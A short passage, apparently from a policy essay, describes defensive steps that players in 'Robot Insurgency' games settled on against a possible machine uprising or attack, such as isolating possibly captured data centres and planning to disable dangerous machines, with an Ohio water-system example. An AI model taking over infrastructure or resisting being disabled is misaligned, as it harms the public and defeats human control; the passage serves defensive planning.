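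Some preparations would help against an attack without giving anyone new power over citizens. Players in the Robot Insurgency games looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, and settled on better cyber defences for infrastructure and the military, isolating data centres that attackers might have taken over, and plans for disabling dangerous machines. In the Ohio example, a spare transformer and pumps that staff could operate by hand would have kept the water running whether the bomber was a Chinese agent or a neighbour.
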